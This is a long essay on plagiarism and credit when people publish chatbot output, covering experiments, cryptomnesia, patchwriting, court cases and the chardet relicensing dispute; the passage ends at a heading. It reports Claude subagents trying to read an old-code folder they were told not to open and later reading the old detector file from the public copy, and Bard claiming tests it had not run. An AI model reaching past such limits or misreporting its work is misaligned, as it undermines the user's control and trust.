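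Failing to credit an idea can be an injustice to a knower only if someone had the idea. The injustice is also slight when thousands of people made the same point, since crediting none of them erases no one in particular. But a pattern of omissions could still be unjust. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, point out that research led by women tends to get fewer citations than comparable research led by men. They want researchers who use model-written text to find the original authors, so that the text does not further erase work that already gets too little credit. Earp and colleagues leave open whether models obscure some groups' work more than others'.

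The last explanation is that uncredited work can harm readers. Earp and colleagues imagine that García found a subtle error in Smith's argument in 1978 and that Müller repaired the argument in 1981. The scholar's essay repeats Smith's ideas but gives readers no way to find García's or Müller's work. Other scholars may then waste time rediscovering the objection and the repair or, worse, build on the mistake. Something similar might happen to the student. Suppose a reviewer had shown that some towns let their walls decay long before anyone brought heavy guns against them, and the historian had then limited the thesis to frontier towns. The chatbot's paragraph might still give the original, refuted thesis.

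This harm doesn't depend on what Smith deserves. It occurs even if the model reached her argument by coincidence, because García's objection applies to the argument wherever it came from. Citing Müller alone would repair most of it. When thousands of people have made a point, readers can usually find discussion of it in any good textbook, although they may need a reference if specialists have abandoned the textbook view. When an argument is new, nobody has criticised it as a whole yet, so readers lose at most the criticism of its parts.

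| Why plagiarism is wrong | One unknown author | Thousands of authors | No earlier author | Effect of a specific AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Weakly, as a kind of trespass | No | No | None |
| False claim to credit | Yes | Yes, though often a small one | Yes | Removes the wrong |
| Distorted allocation of credit | Yes, for the user and the author | Mainly for the user | For the user only | Corrects only the user's share |
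| Injustice to a knower | Yes | Only if omissions follow a pattern | No | None |
| Readers cut off from criticism | Yes, if there was any | Sometimes | Rarely | Warns readers but doesn't tell them where to look |

An honest and specific disclosure deals with nearly everything in the table if the student's paragraph has no earlier author, but much of the wrong remains if it restates one historian's thesis. The student doesn't know which is true, so she cannot know whether her disclosure is enough.

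### What people condemn when the source is a chatbot

Brake and colleagues studied how people judge copying from a chatbot and compared two explanations of why people condemn plagiarism. The explanations correspond closely to denied credit and unearned credit. If people condemn plagiarism because it harms the original creator, they should mind it less when the creator is a machine. If they condemn it because the plagiarist benefits under false pretences, the source should make little difference.

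Brake and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,705 participants in the United States. The participants read about Emma, an aspiring poet who enters a contest with a poem she did not write and claims it as her own. The poem came from a friend, ChatGPT, or a little-known poetry blog.

In the first experiment, 315 people each read one version and rated how immoral Emma's action was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The average rating was 6.18 for copying from the blog, 5.67 for ChatGPT and 5.65 for the friend. The second experiment, with 282 people, varied how much of the poem Emma copied, from 20% to 80%. Ratings rose with the amount copied, and copying from the blog was rated worst at every level. In the third, 111 people used a nine-point scale to rate all three kinds of copying alongside other misdeeds, such as hacking the contest's website. Copying from the blog was again rated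 worst, at 8.33, against 7.99 for ChatGPT and 7.78 for the friend.

Permission may explain these differences. The friend wrote the poem for Emma to submit, and ChatGPT exists to produce text for its users, but the blogger had not given permission. The fourth experiment, with 589 people, and the fifth, with 408, therefore varied whether the source let Emma use the poem or refused. In the fourth, ChatGPT told her either that she could use the poem any way she liked or that she should not share it with anyone. The fifth also changed the contest. A private foundation paid a small prize for every good poem and announced no winners, so Emma did not beat any rivals or mislead a public audience.

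| Source of the poem | Fourth experiment, permission | Fourth experiment, refusal | Fifth experiment, permission | Fifth experiment, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 4.04 | 5.88 | 3.96 | 6.09 |
| Blog | 4.39 | 6.02 | 5.11 | 6.21 |
| ChatGPT | 4.53 | 4.91 | 5.33 | 5.61 |

When a person refused permission, ratings rose by between 1.1 and 2.1 points. When ChatGPT refused, they rose by only 0.4 and 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. People apparently care about the wishes of a human author but hardly at all about a refusal from a chatbot, which fits the idea that they want to protect creators from harm. (Brake and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought ChatGPT could be harmed, so this remains an inference.)

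Yet the average rating never fell much below the middle of the scale, even when the source had agreed. In the fifth experiment, copying from ChatGPT scored above 5 although no creator, competitor or public audience lost anything. Brake and colleagues attribute this steady disapproval to the false benefit. Similarly, Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) cite earlier studies in which people condemned plagiarism that caused no financial loss or had no clear victim.

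Once every source gave permission, the differences between sources disappeared in the fourth experiment but not in the fifth, where copying from a willing friend scored more than a point lower than copying from ChatGPT or the blog. Brake and colleagues say they are unsure why the two experiments differ, though they summarise their results by saying that the differences disappeared. They excluded 236 people from the fifth experiment, over a third of the participants, mostly for failing questions about the unusual contest rules, but including them didn't change the overall pattern. Some participants may also have objected to ChatGPT itself, for instance because companies train such models on people's writing without consent.

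That last possibility matters here because the experiments treated ChatGPT as the whole source, and Emma's story never mentioned a poet whose work the model had learned from. The ratings for ChatGPT therefore show how people judge unearned credit when they see no human author, which is the student's situation only if her paragraph has no earlier author. If participants had learned that ChatGPT's poem closely followed one by a forgotten poet, they might have judged Emma as harshly as they did for copying from the blog. They might also have blamed her less because she didn't know. Judgements about poems may not carry over to history articles or software, and Brake and colleagues recommend testing academic writing and code next.

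### Whether users must look for the source

Lemley and Ouellette conclude that disclosing the use of AI is not enough. They leave open whether someone who declares that AI came up with their ideas has plagiarised, but they think failing to search in good faith for the work behind the output is bad academic practice either way. They want universities and journals to deal with the problem through their own norms and sanctions, as they always have, rather than involve the courts.

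Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, agrees that plagiarism should not be illegal but doubts that the norm against it is justified. By his account, Lemley and Ouellette defend the norm by claiming that the prospect of being cited encourages scholars to produce more work, and that authors and readers deserve attribution. Frye replies that there is no evidence for the first claim. He says scholars write to get jobs, tenure, promotion and research money, and that citation is a weak incentive because most scholarship is never cited. On the second claim, Frye judges rules only by their results and says he does not know what evidence could show that anyone is entitled to attribution. In 2015 Lemley criticised people who defend intellectual property as a right regardless of its effects, calling their view faith-based, and Frye now says the same of Lemley's defence of plagiarism norms.

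Even if few scholars write in order to be cited, Lemley and Ouellette could still defend the norm by its results. The rewards that Frye lists depend heavily on publications. A hiring committee reads an article as evidence of what its author can do, and the article would be much weaker evidence if authors could freely sign other people's ideas. No one has measured this effect either, but the argument relies on the incentives that Frye accepts.

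Frye has a good answer to this. If the student says that ChatGPT wrote the paragraph, the committee knows not to give her credit for it, and she doesn't need to find the historian. The need for honest records therefore supports a duty to disclose, but not a duty to search for the source. Disclosure still leaves the historian without credit and readers without references, so a duty to search has to rest on those problems.

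Frye gives readers too little weight. He argues that attribution helps them only by telling them who owns an idea, but a reader who finds García's objection through a reference to Smith learns that the argument contains an error. In an essay for Techdirt, Frye advises scholars to quote and cite when it helps readers. By that standard, a scholar who knows about Smith should cite her. The remaining disagreement is over whether a scholar who doesn't know about her has to look for earlier work.

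Frye questions the point of an author searching for a passage's precedents, since anyone can do it. But if a hundred readers want to know where an argument comes from, one search by the author could save each of them an hour. The author also knows what they asked the chatbot and which claims the article relies on.

Frye's other reason is that whatever a model produces is probably conventional wisdom. His own experience may have encouraged this view. His *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo* contains a law review article that he assembled in October 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5's replies, adding only a title, headings and footnotes, and he freely admits that it is remarkable only for its mediocrity. But that is one article, by a model that is now very old, on a subject that many people were already discussing. Given the copying that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found, Frye's assumption is reasonable for a paragraph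 of background but risky for an article's central claim. The effort a user owes should therefore depend on how important the passage is to the work. Lemley and Ouellette's standard of good faith allows for this. Frye is arguing against a stricter duty to attribute every idea that the model copied, which nobody could fulfil.

Berry also thinks it is impossible to give full credit. Scholars assemble their ideas from half-remembered reading, classes and conversations, and a bibliography of everything that influenced an article would be longer than the article. Berry concludes that language models have merely exposed individual authorship as a myth. No one has ever credited all their influences, but scholars only try to credit the work on which an article particularly depends, and they should still do that even though they can't credit everything. Berry also says that generated text does not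 contain Smith's ideas in any recoverable form. That may be true of most output, but Gupta and Pruthi's experts recovered the method of a 2023 paper step by step. Berry agrees that citations affect who gets hired, promoted and funded. As long as they do, leaving someone out has consequences, even if individual authorship is a myth.

Frye's most serious objection is that citation norms favour people who are already well known. He compares the norms to fences that established scholars put up around common land, and cites evidence Merton published in 1968 that credit tends to go to those who already have it. A duty to search could make this worse, because a hurried user will cite whichever paper a search tool lists first, and that is more likely to be a famous review than Smith's article. Radu and Rocher criticise authors who make the same error by citing famous figures and overlooking the original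 source.

But Frye's alternative, that authors should give credit only when they think it helpful or deserved, would probably serve Smith no better. He lists finding a scholar's work unhelpful and finding the scholar odious among the reasons someone might withhold a citation. Well-connected authors would still get cited under a voluntary system, but an obscure author from 1975 has few friends left in the field and depends on people feeling obliged to look for her.

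Frye's argument about punishment is stronger. He calls plagiarism the only capital offence in scholarship and says that even an unsubstantiated accusation leaves a permanent stain. That penalty would be absurd for a scholar who searched carefully and missed one obscure paper. Lemley and Ouellette's distinction between plagiarism and bad scholarly practice allows a milder response, such as a published correction that names Smith. If a user never searched, a university would have to decide how much the user is at fault.

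## Who is responsible for copying that nobody noticed

People copied without noticing long before chatbots existed, and psychologists, judges and writing teachers have had to decide how to view it. Their answers are a starting point for assessing the responsibility of the student who published the paragraph about town walls, the chatbot that produced it, and the company that built the chatbot.

### Cryptomnesia in the laboratory

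Alan Brown and Dana Murphy of Southern Methodist University published the classic experiments on cryptomnesia in 1989. According to the university's excerpt from a *Wall Street Journal* article by Adam Grant, participants sat in groups of four and took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals until each person had given four examples from every category. Each participant then tried to write down their own 16 examples, followed by 16 new ones.

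In the first task, 75% of participants claimed as their own at least one example that somebody else had given. In the second, 71% wrote down an example as new when another group member had already given it, usually the person who had spoken just before them. Only 8% repeated an example of their own.

Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives a much smaller figure for these experiments, 3 to 9 percent. This is the share of answers that were copied, while the larger figures are the share of people who copied at least once. If each of a person's 16 answers has an 8% chance of being someone else's, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%.

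Some of these slips may not have been sincere. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy made people fill every line, so participants who ran out of memories may have written answers they doubted. Hollins and colleagues therefore had people work in pairs and let them stop when they liked. The errors remained, and they became more common after a delay. People also credited their own answers to their partners more often than they claimed their partners' answers. This looks more like losing track of who said what than like disguised theft. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, also finds that explanation the most plausible. Hollins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people made the same errors even when they were told to avoid them or rewarded for doing so.

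Two further experiments more closely resemble using a chatbot. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall which words they had found themselves and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner had pairs take turns solving anagrams while squeezing a handgrip. People claimed their partner's answers more often if they had squeezed hard during the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared. Effort unrelated to the anagram made the answer feel like their own. Someone who spends an hour rewording prompts until a good paragraph appears may overrate their part in it for a similar reason.

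### "My Sweet Lord"

Courts have had to decide what a person owes for copying of this kind. The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, sued George Harrison for copyright infringement over his 1970 hit "My Sweet Lord". Judge Richard Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, found the two songs virtually identical. Each repeats a three-note phrase four times and then a five-note phrase three or four times. Both phrases were common on their own, but even Harrison's expert had never come across that sequence elsewhere. Both songs also have an extra grace note in the same place.

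Harrison testified that the song grew out of some chords he played backstage in Copenhagen while singing "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna", and that it took its final shape in a London studio where the singer Billy Preston was recording it. He could not recall how he came up with the tune. Owen did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately. He concluded that Harrison had subconsciously known the combination of sounds would work, because it had already worked in a song he no longer remembered. Owen still found infringement, because Harrison had heard "He's So Fine" and his song was the same. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that a defence of innocent intent would be very hard to test, though innocence might affect what the infringer has to pay.

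A footnote in the "My Sweet Lord" ruling matters more for chatbots than the ruling's famous sentence about the subconscious. Judge Owen thought that Billy Preston, not George Harrison, may well have come up with the five-note phrase and the grace note that pointed to copying. He called this immaterial because Harrison was credited as the composer and so was responsible for the tune no matter who had thought of it.

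However, a person can owe money for an honest mistake, so copyright liability is not a moral judgment. Owen decided who owned a melody. Harrison wrote in his autobiography that he had not consciously noticed the similarity, and asked himself, "Why didn't I realize?"

### Patchwriting

Writing teachers see unintended copying mostly in their students' work. The American writing scholar Rebecca Moore Howard coined the word "patchwriting" in 1992, according to Karen Gardiner of the University of Alabama. A patchwriter copies from a source and then deletes some words, changes the grammar or swaps in synonyms.

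*Patchwriting* (Nelms, 2015) compares two paraphrases of a passage on professional wrestling by the sociologist Michael Atkinson. Atkinson writes that mainstream sports hold back from open violence, whereas wrestling "dives in head first". The patchwritten version says that wrestling "unapologetically revels in the same type of violence", and it follows the original sentence by sentence. The acceptable paraphrase begins "Most sports do not encourage blatant acts of violence" and uses new sentence structures. Both credit Atkinson with the idea and give page numbers, but the patchwriter conceals how much of the phrasing is his.

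Howard regards patchwriting as an almost inevitable stage in learning to write for a new field. Students who rework a difficult passage understand it better and pick up the vocabulary and sentence patterns that specialists use. The linguist Diane Pecorari interviewed students who were writing in English as a second language, and Nelms reports the rules they had worked out for themselves. Graciela believed she had to keep the key words in their original order to preserve the meaning. Ingrid thought background information never needed a citation. These students wrote this way deliberately, without intending to cheat.

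Pecorari counts patchwriting as plagiarism even though it lacks deceptive intent. The Council of Writing Program Administrators, the American body for people who run university writing courses, disagrees. *Plagiarism, Patchwriting, and Undergraduate Students* (2017) quotes the Council's definition, which covers only a writer who "deliberately" uses someone else's material and separates this from careless citation.

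A chatbot's rewording of a source can look exactly like patchwriting, but Howard's defence of patchwriting does not cover it. She excuses the practice because the writer learns from it. A model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so it learns nothing, and a student who pastes in the result has not done the rewording they would have learned from.

### Ghostwriting and borrowed wording

In ghostwriting, the people involved know about the copying. Tony Schwartz wrote *The Art of the Deal* for Donald Trump. Junior officials draft replies to citizens that go out under the department head's signature. Martin reports that defenders of such arrangements sometimes say the signatory is taking responsibility for the outcome, and objects that nobody explains why this requires hiding the writer.

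When a colleague reads a scholar's draft and suggests a better phrase, the scholar can simply use it. *Not (Entirely) in Their Own Words* (2010), an essay on the ethics of school writing, calls this a "textual gift" and contrasts it with plagiarism policies for students, which seem to forbid accepting such gifts.

These customs depend on the consent of the person who supplied the words. A speechwriter can give away her own sentences, but not those she copied from a rival's speech, and the politician who reads them out will have to apologise to the rival. A chatbot's user is in the same position as the politician. Nobody needs ChatGPT's permission to use its phrasing, but if the text repeats a historian's thesis, the user must still credit the historian.

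### Intent, carelessness or neither

Published rules differ sharply on what has to be true of a person's state of mind.

| Norm | State of mind it requires |
|---|---|
| US copyright law, as applied to "My Sweet Lord" | None |
| Helgesson and Eriksson's definition of plagiarism | None |
| Most scholarly codes of conduct, according to Earp and colleagues | No intent |
| Council of Writing Program Administrators | Deliberate use |
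| US federal rule on research misconduct | Intent, knowledge or recklessness |

Much of the disagreement comes from rules that serve different purposes. A journal that prints a correction naming the historian needs only to know that the paragraph came from her book, or that she had the idea first. A university that wants to punish the student must find some fault on the student's part. The federal rule is about punishment. It excludes honest error but covers recklessness, which it defines as indifference to a known risk.

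The student never read the historian's book, so she can't have forgotten it. In that respect she is more innocent than Harrison, who had heard the song. But she knew, or should have known, that chatbots restate other people's ideas without naming them. "Indifference to a known risk" is a fair description of what she did if she made the paragraph the centre of her article and never looked for earlier work, but it is too strong if she used the paragraph only for a sentence of background.

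The user's fault also depends on how the historian's work reached the text. Earp and colleagues describe a gradient of blame, which is greatest for a user who pasted in the article and failed to read it properly. If the chatbot found the article by searching, either the user or the tool's designer could have traced the source. If the idea came from what the model retained from training, the connection may be invisible to everyone.

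### Whether a model can plagiarise

Martin thinks the chatbot is a plagiarist too. A model has no interests to advance, so its copying is neither competitive, like a cheating student's, nor institutionalised, like a politician's use of speechwriters. Martin therefore adds another type, automated plagiarism, for software that does what human plagiarists do but without their motives. He draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats objects as well as people as actors. On this view, a student who hands in a chatbot's essay is copying from another plagiarist. Martin does not extend the term to spell-checkers, because human copyeditors are not accused of plagiarism for doing the same job.

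The opposing view is that only people can plagiarise. Martin attributes this view to Lemley and Ouellette's article and considers it reasonable, because people write with purposes and use judgement, whereas he says a model just follows instructions to produce probable text. Lack of intent is a weak argument for this view, though, since most codes of conduct count unintended copying by people as plagiarism.

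A better ground for assigning responsibility is that plagiarism involves presenting the work as one's own. George Harrison released "My Sweet Lord" under his own name. A chatbot's paragraph on town walls usually includes no claim about who first had the idea, so the false claim arises when a student puts her name on it. But chatbots sometimes produce false claims about credit themselves, whether or not these count as plagiarism. Google's Bard wrote "we" about tests it had not run, and a chatbot may tell a user that an old result is new.

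Whether we call a model's copying plagiarism matters little for assigning blame. Martin presents the term as an analogy with human plagiarism, and both those who accept it and those who reject it can agree that the student is at fault and that reproaching software is pointless. But an editor who is satisfied with "the model plagiarised" may fail to ask what the author and the company did.

### The responsibility gap

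In Earp and colleagues' example, a senior colleague who has forgotten reading Smith passes on Smith's idea, and a younger scholar who repeats it in good faith can shift part of the blame to the colleague. If a chatbot supplied the idea, the scholar cannot shift any blame to it, because punishing a language model would be absurd and its apology would mean nothing. Earp and colleagues conclude that some of the blame disappears. They call this a responsibility gap, Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for cases where harm occurs but there is no obvious agent to blame.

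If the colleague sincerely forgot Smith, as most of Brown and Murphy's participants forgot who had named at least one example, he doesn't deserve much blame either, so human copying can also do harm that is nobody's fault.

A chatbot's developers also share responsibility, although no engineer decided to leave out Smith and nobody could have predicted that one scholar's prompt would produce her argument. Developers decide whether to strip authors' names from the training text, whether the product searches for sources and links to them, and how confidently it tells a user that an idea is new. They can know that some fraction of answers will restate a particular author without credit, even if they can't know which answers. Similarly, a bottling company that knows one bottle in a thousand will leak is responsible for the leaks, even if it doesn't know which bottles will leak.

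On this view, the company is responsible for how often its product hides a source, and the user is responsible for publishing a particular paragraph without looking for its sources. Earp and colleagues are more tentative. They ask whether developers have a duty to improve attribution, but say only that doing so would be difficult and have considerable benefits. Companies cannot have a meaningful duty to trace every sentence to its origins, because nobody knows how to do it. They can, however, have a duty to keep authors' names and to stop their products from announcing discoveries after a cursory search, since both are possible now.

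Someone can remedy copying even when no one is to blame for it. Judge Owen did not need to find Harrison at fault to rule for the owner of the earlier song.

### Whether a duty to check is fair

Recent proposals and rules make the user mostly responsible. In May 2026, Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, recommended that definitions of research misconduct state that a person can commit it while using generative AI. According to Northwestern University, they expect word-for-word copying to matter less because chatbots reword text so easily, but they expect plagiarism of ideas to remain a problem. They want to make clear that users are responsible for avoiding it. Penalties for misconduct include retraction, loss of research funding, dismissal and withdrawal of a degree.

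The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for the work. It holds human authors responsible for whatever they submit, and says they should be able to assert that their work contains no plagiarism, including in the parts that AI produced.

Nobody can honestly meet that last requirement if it is taken literally, because even a careful search can miss a source. Whether a duty to search is worth imposing depends on how effective searching is.

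Suppose that one in four research ideas from a chatbot restates a particular earlier work, which is close to the rate that source authors confirmed in Gupta and Pruthi's study, and that a careful search finds that work half the time. If 200 users each get one idea from a chatbot and search for its source, 50 of them have an idea that restates an earlier work. Of those 50, 25 find the work and can cite it. The other 25 find nothing, and neither do the 150 whose ideas have no such source. A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the risk that an idea restates a particular earlier work from one in four to 25 in 175, or one in seven.

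The duty to search is worth having because it gets half of the hidden authors their credit. But one in seven of the users who searched and found nothing will still publish somebody else's idea. If universities treated those 25 users like people who never searched, users would have much less reason to search. Evidence of a real search, such as a list of queries and people consulted, should defeat a charge of recklessness, but it should not entitle the user to claim that the idea is new.

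The best check is often another person. Harrison couldn't hear "He's So Fine" in his own song, and the musicians around him didn't point it out, but Owen thought the similarity obvious to a listener. A group called the Belmonts later recorded "My Sweet Lord" and jokingly mixed in words from the older song. They could have warned Harrison about the similarity, and a historian of fortification might do the same for the student by email. A user who knows neither the field nor anyone in it can avoid most of the risk by bringing their own argument and using the chatbot only to improve the prose.

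### Whether models only do what human learners do

The defence made in *The Robots are Here*, that models learn from other people's work much as human writers do, rests on two premises:

1. People who learn from others and write from what they have learned owe no credit for the learning.
2. A model that writes from its training does the same thing as those people.

The conclusion is that nobody owes credit for what a model writes. The first premise is true of common knowledge but not of a colleague's distinctive thesis. The second premise combines several comparisons that give different results.

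The largest OLMo model that can be traced to its training data learned from 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading that much text would take a person more than 60,000 years at 300 words a minute, eight hours a day. This scale doesn't make any single paragraph more likely to be plagiarised, and for common ideas it makes each source's share smaller. But it makes evidence of exposure to a source nearly useless. In Harrison's case, the fact that he had heard the older song counted against him. A model has probably trained on some version of almost any well-known work, so an investigator learns little from finding that it was exposed to one. Mistakes can also reach more people, because a chatbot may give the same uncredited argument to thousands, while a forgetful colleague misleads a few.

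Martin notes that people and models both draw on many sources and attribute them badly. Yet Brown and Murphy's participants got more than 90% of answers right, and people usually remember something about where an idea came from, at least for a while. A model's weights hold no such record. A model can name the author of a famous theory only because the two appear together in its training text. For an obscure article, it may have learned the argument but not the author's name.

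An editor can ask a person where an idea came from, and the person can check old notes, remember a lecture or admit to a bad habit. A chatbot's account of its sources is just more generated text unless it runs a search, and then it is looking for precedents as any outsider would. The results can still be useful, but they can't serve as an admission of copying.

Patchwriting benefits students because they learn to write and may later produce work that others cite. When a chatbot does the rewording, the company earns money and the user gets a paragraph. Kreuder (2023), in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, adds that people who put their writing online could not have agreed to this use because they did not know it was coming. Like Startari's, this complaint about training is reasonable, but it doesn't help decide which paragraphs need a footnote.

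Kreuder argues that a model's output is wholly determined by what went into it, whereas human learners have spontaneity. He infers that everyone whose work was in the training data should be credited as a part owner. He therefore considers passing off a chatbot's text as one's own an order of magnitude worse than ordinary plagiarism, because it slights hundreds or thousands of people. His premise about models is doubtful, because most chatbots choose words partly at random, and Claude has produced ideas that were not established until after its training ended.

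Even if a chatbot were exactly like a well-read person who forgets sources, the comparison would not excuse the student, who would be in the position of a scholar relying on such a person's advice. Human learners can themselves be held liable for copying they did not notice, as Harrison was when Owen decided against him.

### Credit for good output and blame for bad

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues (2023) argue, in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, that people who use generative AI earn less credit for good output than blame for bad output, because praise and blame have different conditions. Readers admire an argument because its author had the skill to work it out. A student who publishes an AI-generated paragraph didn't work out its argument, so she gets little credit if it is excellent. But she can deserve blame just for publishing carelessly, so she is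 criticised if the paragraph turns out to be a historian's.

In ghostwriting, the person who signs the text customarily gets the credit as well as the blame. A politician receives the applause for a speechwriter's best line and the complaints about the worst. Martin would say that this shows what is wrong with ghostwriting. Where authorship is evidence of ability, as in a university, it is fairer for signatories to take the blame for words that aren't theirs without getting the credit.

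It may be too harsh on users who work hard. Earp and colleagues observe that much of the intellectual labour in using a chatbot goes into the prompts, and a scholar who supplies the question, rejects six weak answers and spots the flaw in the seventh deserves recognition. But Preston and Wegner's handgrip experiment suggests that effort can make an answer feel like one's own when it isn't. Users therefore shouldn't be the judges of their own contribution, and the saved conversation is better evidence of it than their impression.

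Authors have a reason to hide that a chatbot supplied their argument, because if they declare it, they lose the credit but are still responsible for the argument. If they stay silent, they keep the credit unless someone finds out. Universities and journals can reduce this temptation by being lenient with authors who declared the chatbot's part and searched for sources in good faith.

Mathematicians are arguing publicly about credit and responsibility because AI systems have begun to prove important theorems. *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers on these proofs as a company, Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, and the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

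Listing Claude as an author tells readers truthfully where the proof came from, but a model can't answer a letter from someone who recognises their own lemma. A company listed as the author can reply, correct the paper and change its practices, though its name doesn't show which people, if any, understood the proof. Reserving authorship for humans guarantees that a person is responsible. If that person only typed in the question, however, the byline credits them with work they didn't do, which is Martin's objection to ghostwriting.

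Being listed as an author has usually meant both claiming to have done the work and promising to answer for it. For AI mathematics, it would be clearer for a paper to state what the model did and, separately, name a person who has read the proof and looked for its precedents. Software can check that every step of a proof is valid, but it doesn't check whether a step came from somebody's unpublished thesis.

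## Code rewritten by a model: the chardet dispute

The programmer who published a chatbot's function for merging overlapping calendar bookings has an easier defence than the student with the paragraph on town walls. The usual solution sorts the bookings by start time and joins each one to the previous one if the two overlap. Beginners learn it as an exercise, and nobody expects a programmer to say where they learned it. This defence is harder to make for a whole program. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a popular program, replaced it with a version that a language model had written, and the program's original author objected.

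### How programmers give credit

Programmers constantly reuse one another's code, usually under open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on a program if they meet certain conditions. The MIT licence has very few conditions. Anyone who passes on the software must keep its copyright notice and the licence text in "all copies or substantial portions" of it. The notice names the copyright holder, so in practice it also serves as credit.

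A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a changed version to do so under the same terms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The LGPL is a milder form for libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. A program under any licence can use an LGPL library, but a changed version of the library itself must stay under the LGPL.

Programmers also give credit that no licence requires. QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, has a contributor guide called *Code provenance*. Under the guide, a reviewer who suggests a short piece of code doesn't normally have to sign the patch, because the piece is too small for copyright to matter. The guide still calls it good practice to add a "Suggested-by" line with the reviewer's name if the suggestion was not trivial. It also says that someone who revives another person's abandoned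 patch should keep the first author's name on it, say where they found it, and note who did which part.

### A rewrite in five days

Chardet is a Python library that guesses how a file encodes its text. A computer stores text as bytes, and the same bytes can mean different things in different encodings. The bytes C4 E3 are the Chinese character 你 in GB2312 but are invalid in UTF-8, which most web pages use. Files often don't state their encoding, so a program that opens them has to guess.

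Mark Pilgrim released the Python library chardet in 2006. He had translated it by hand from a detector that Mozilla wrote in another language, so it inherited the LGPL from Mozilla's code. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over the library the next year. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, which comes with every copy of Python, but the LGPL ruled it out. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard's complaint from 2021 that he would change the licence if he could, but that the original LGPL code prevented it.

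By 2026 the library was also slow. According to Blanchard's account of the rewrite, version 6 identified 88% of his test files correctly but processed only 11 files a second, because every language he added slowed it down. In late February he typed a list of requirements on his phone. The new version had to keep the name and the public interface (the functions that other programs call) and contain no GPL or LGPL code. He gave the list to Claude in an empty project folder and told it not to look at the existing library. Five days later he had a version that was 41 times faster and more accurate, and on 2 March he released it as chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence.

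Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and wrote on the project's page that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He added that using a code generator gave them no extra rights.

### What a clean room is for

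Pilgrim's objection refers to the clean-room rewrite, a method companies have used since the 1980s in which the people who write the new program never see the original. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, gives the most famous example. In 1982 Compaq wanted to sell computers compatible with IBM's, so it needed its own version of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team wrote a new program from the specification alone, so any similarities between the two programs could not be the result of that team copying IBM's code.

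Blanchard conceded to Pilgrim that he had no such separation, since he had maintained the old code for more than a decade. He argued that a clean room is only a way to make sure that the new program isn't a derivative work, which in copyright law means a new work that incorporates protected material from an earlier one. He proposed to measure the finished code to show that it wasn't derivative.

He had Claude write the code because he had carried the old design in his head for years and thought people would doubt the independence of anything he wrote himself. Meeker, writing as a licensing lawyer in *The Chardet Controversy*, likewise suggests that an AI can be a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the new code. But Claude was not neutral in the way Compaq's second team was, because it had probably been trained on every public version of chardet.

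### What the model read and what it remembered

Blanchard later published the full transcripts of his sessions, with a log of each request Claude made to access the old project. Some came from subagents, helper processes that Claude starts to do part of a job.

| Date | What Claude tried to read | On whose initiative | What it took from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The folder holding the old code, twice | A subagent's | Nothing, because Blanchard refused permission |
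| 25 February | A file that sorts encodings by era | Blanchard's | Which encoding belongs to which era |
| 25 February | The old script for training language models and a table of languages | Blanchard's | Lists matching encodings to languages, and character substitutions |
| 26 February | The opening file of versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude's, for a speed comparison Blanchard had requested | Names and types of parameters |
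| 27 February | The main detector file of version 6.0.0, all 567 lines | Subagents' | A threshold of 0.20, a table of encoding names and some default settings |

In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started "with no access to the old source tree". The log shows that this was true only of the folder on his computer, because Claude fetched files from the public copy. Willison had already noticed one of these files in the published plans.

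The last entry is the most serious. Blanchard admits that the detector file contains design patterns from Mozilla and that this was the kind of exposure he had tried to avoid. In mitigation, he says that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and was only adding compatibility with old settings. He also counts 510 of the 567 lines as his own and only 32 as Pilgrim's. That count comes from git, the software that records a project's changes. Git credits each line to whoever last altered it, so the count doesn't show who designed the file.

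According to Blanchard's log, Claude never opened the files that did the detecting. It did not entirely need to, because it had learned the core mechanism in training. When Blanchard asked Claude Opus 4.6 to describe chardet's design from memory, without searching or opening any files, it explained that mechanism correctly. For each encoding, the old library has one table that sorts every possible byte into a class and a second table that gives the next state from the current state and the class. Claude traced the bytes C4 E3 through these tables for three encodings and explained why GB2312 would rank first.

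The model left out three of the library's detectors, got a formula for UTF-8 wrong, and described the class hierarchy incorrectly. It also gave names such as ME_ONE and ME_TWO to intermediate states that the real code only numbers. Blanchard concludes that the model knew the architecture thoroughly but could not reliably copy the source code.

The test supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Blanchard asked for a description, which is a poor way to elicit exact wording. The *Harry Potter* test instead asked for the continuation of an opening. In any case, a programmer can reuse a design without remembering any of the code.

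### How JPlag compares programs

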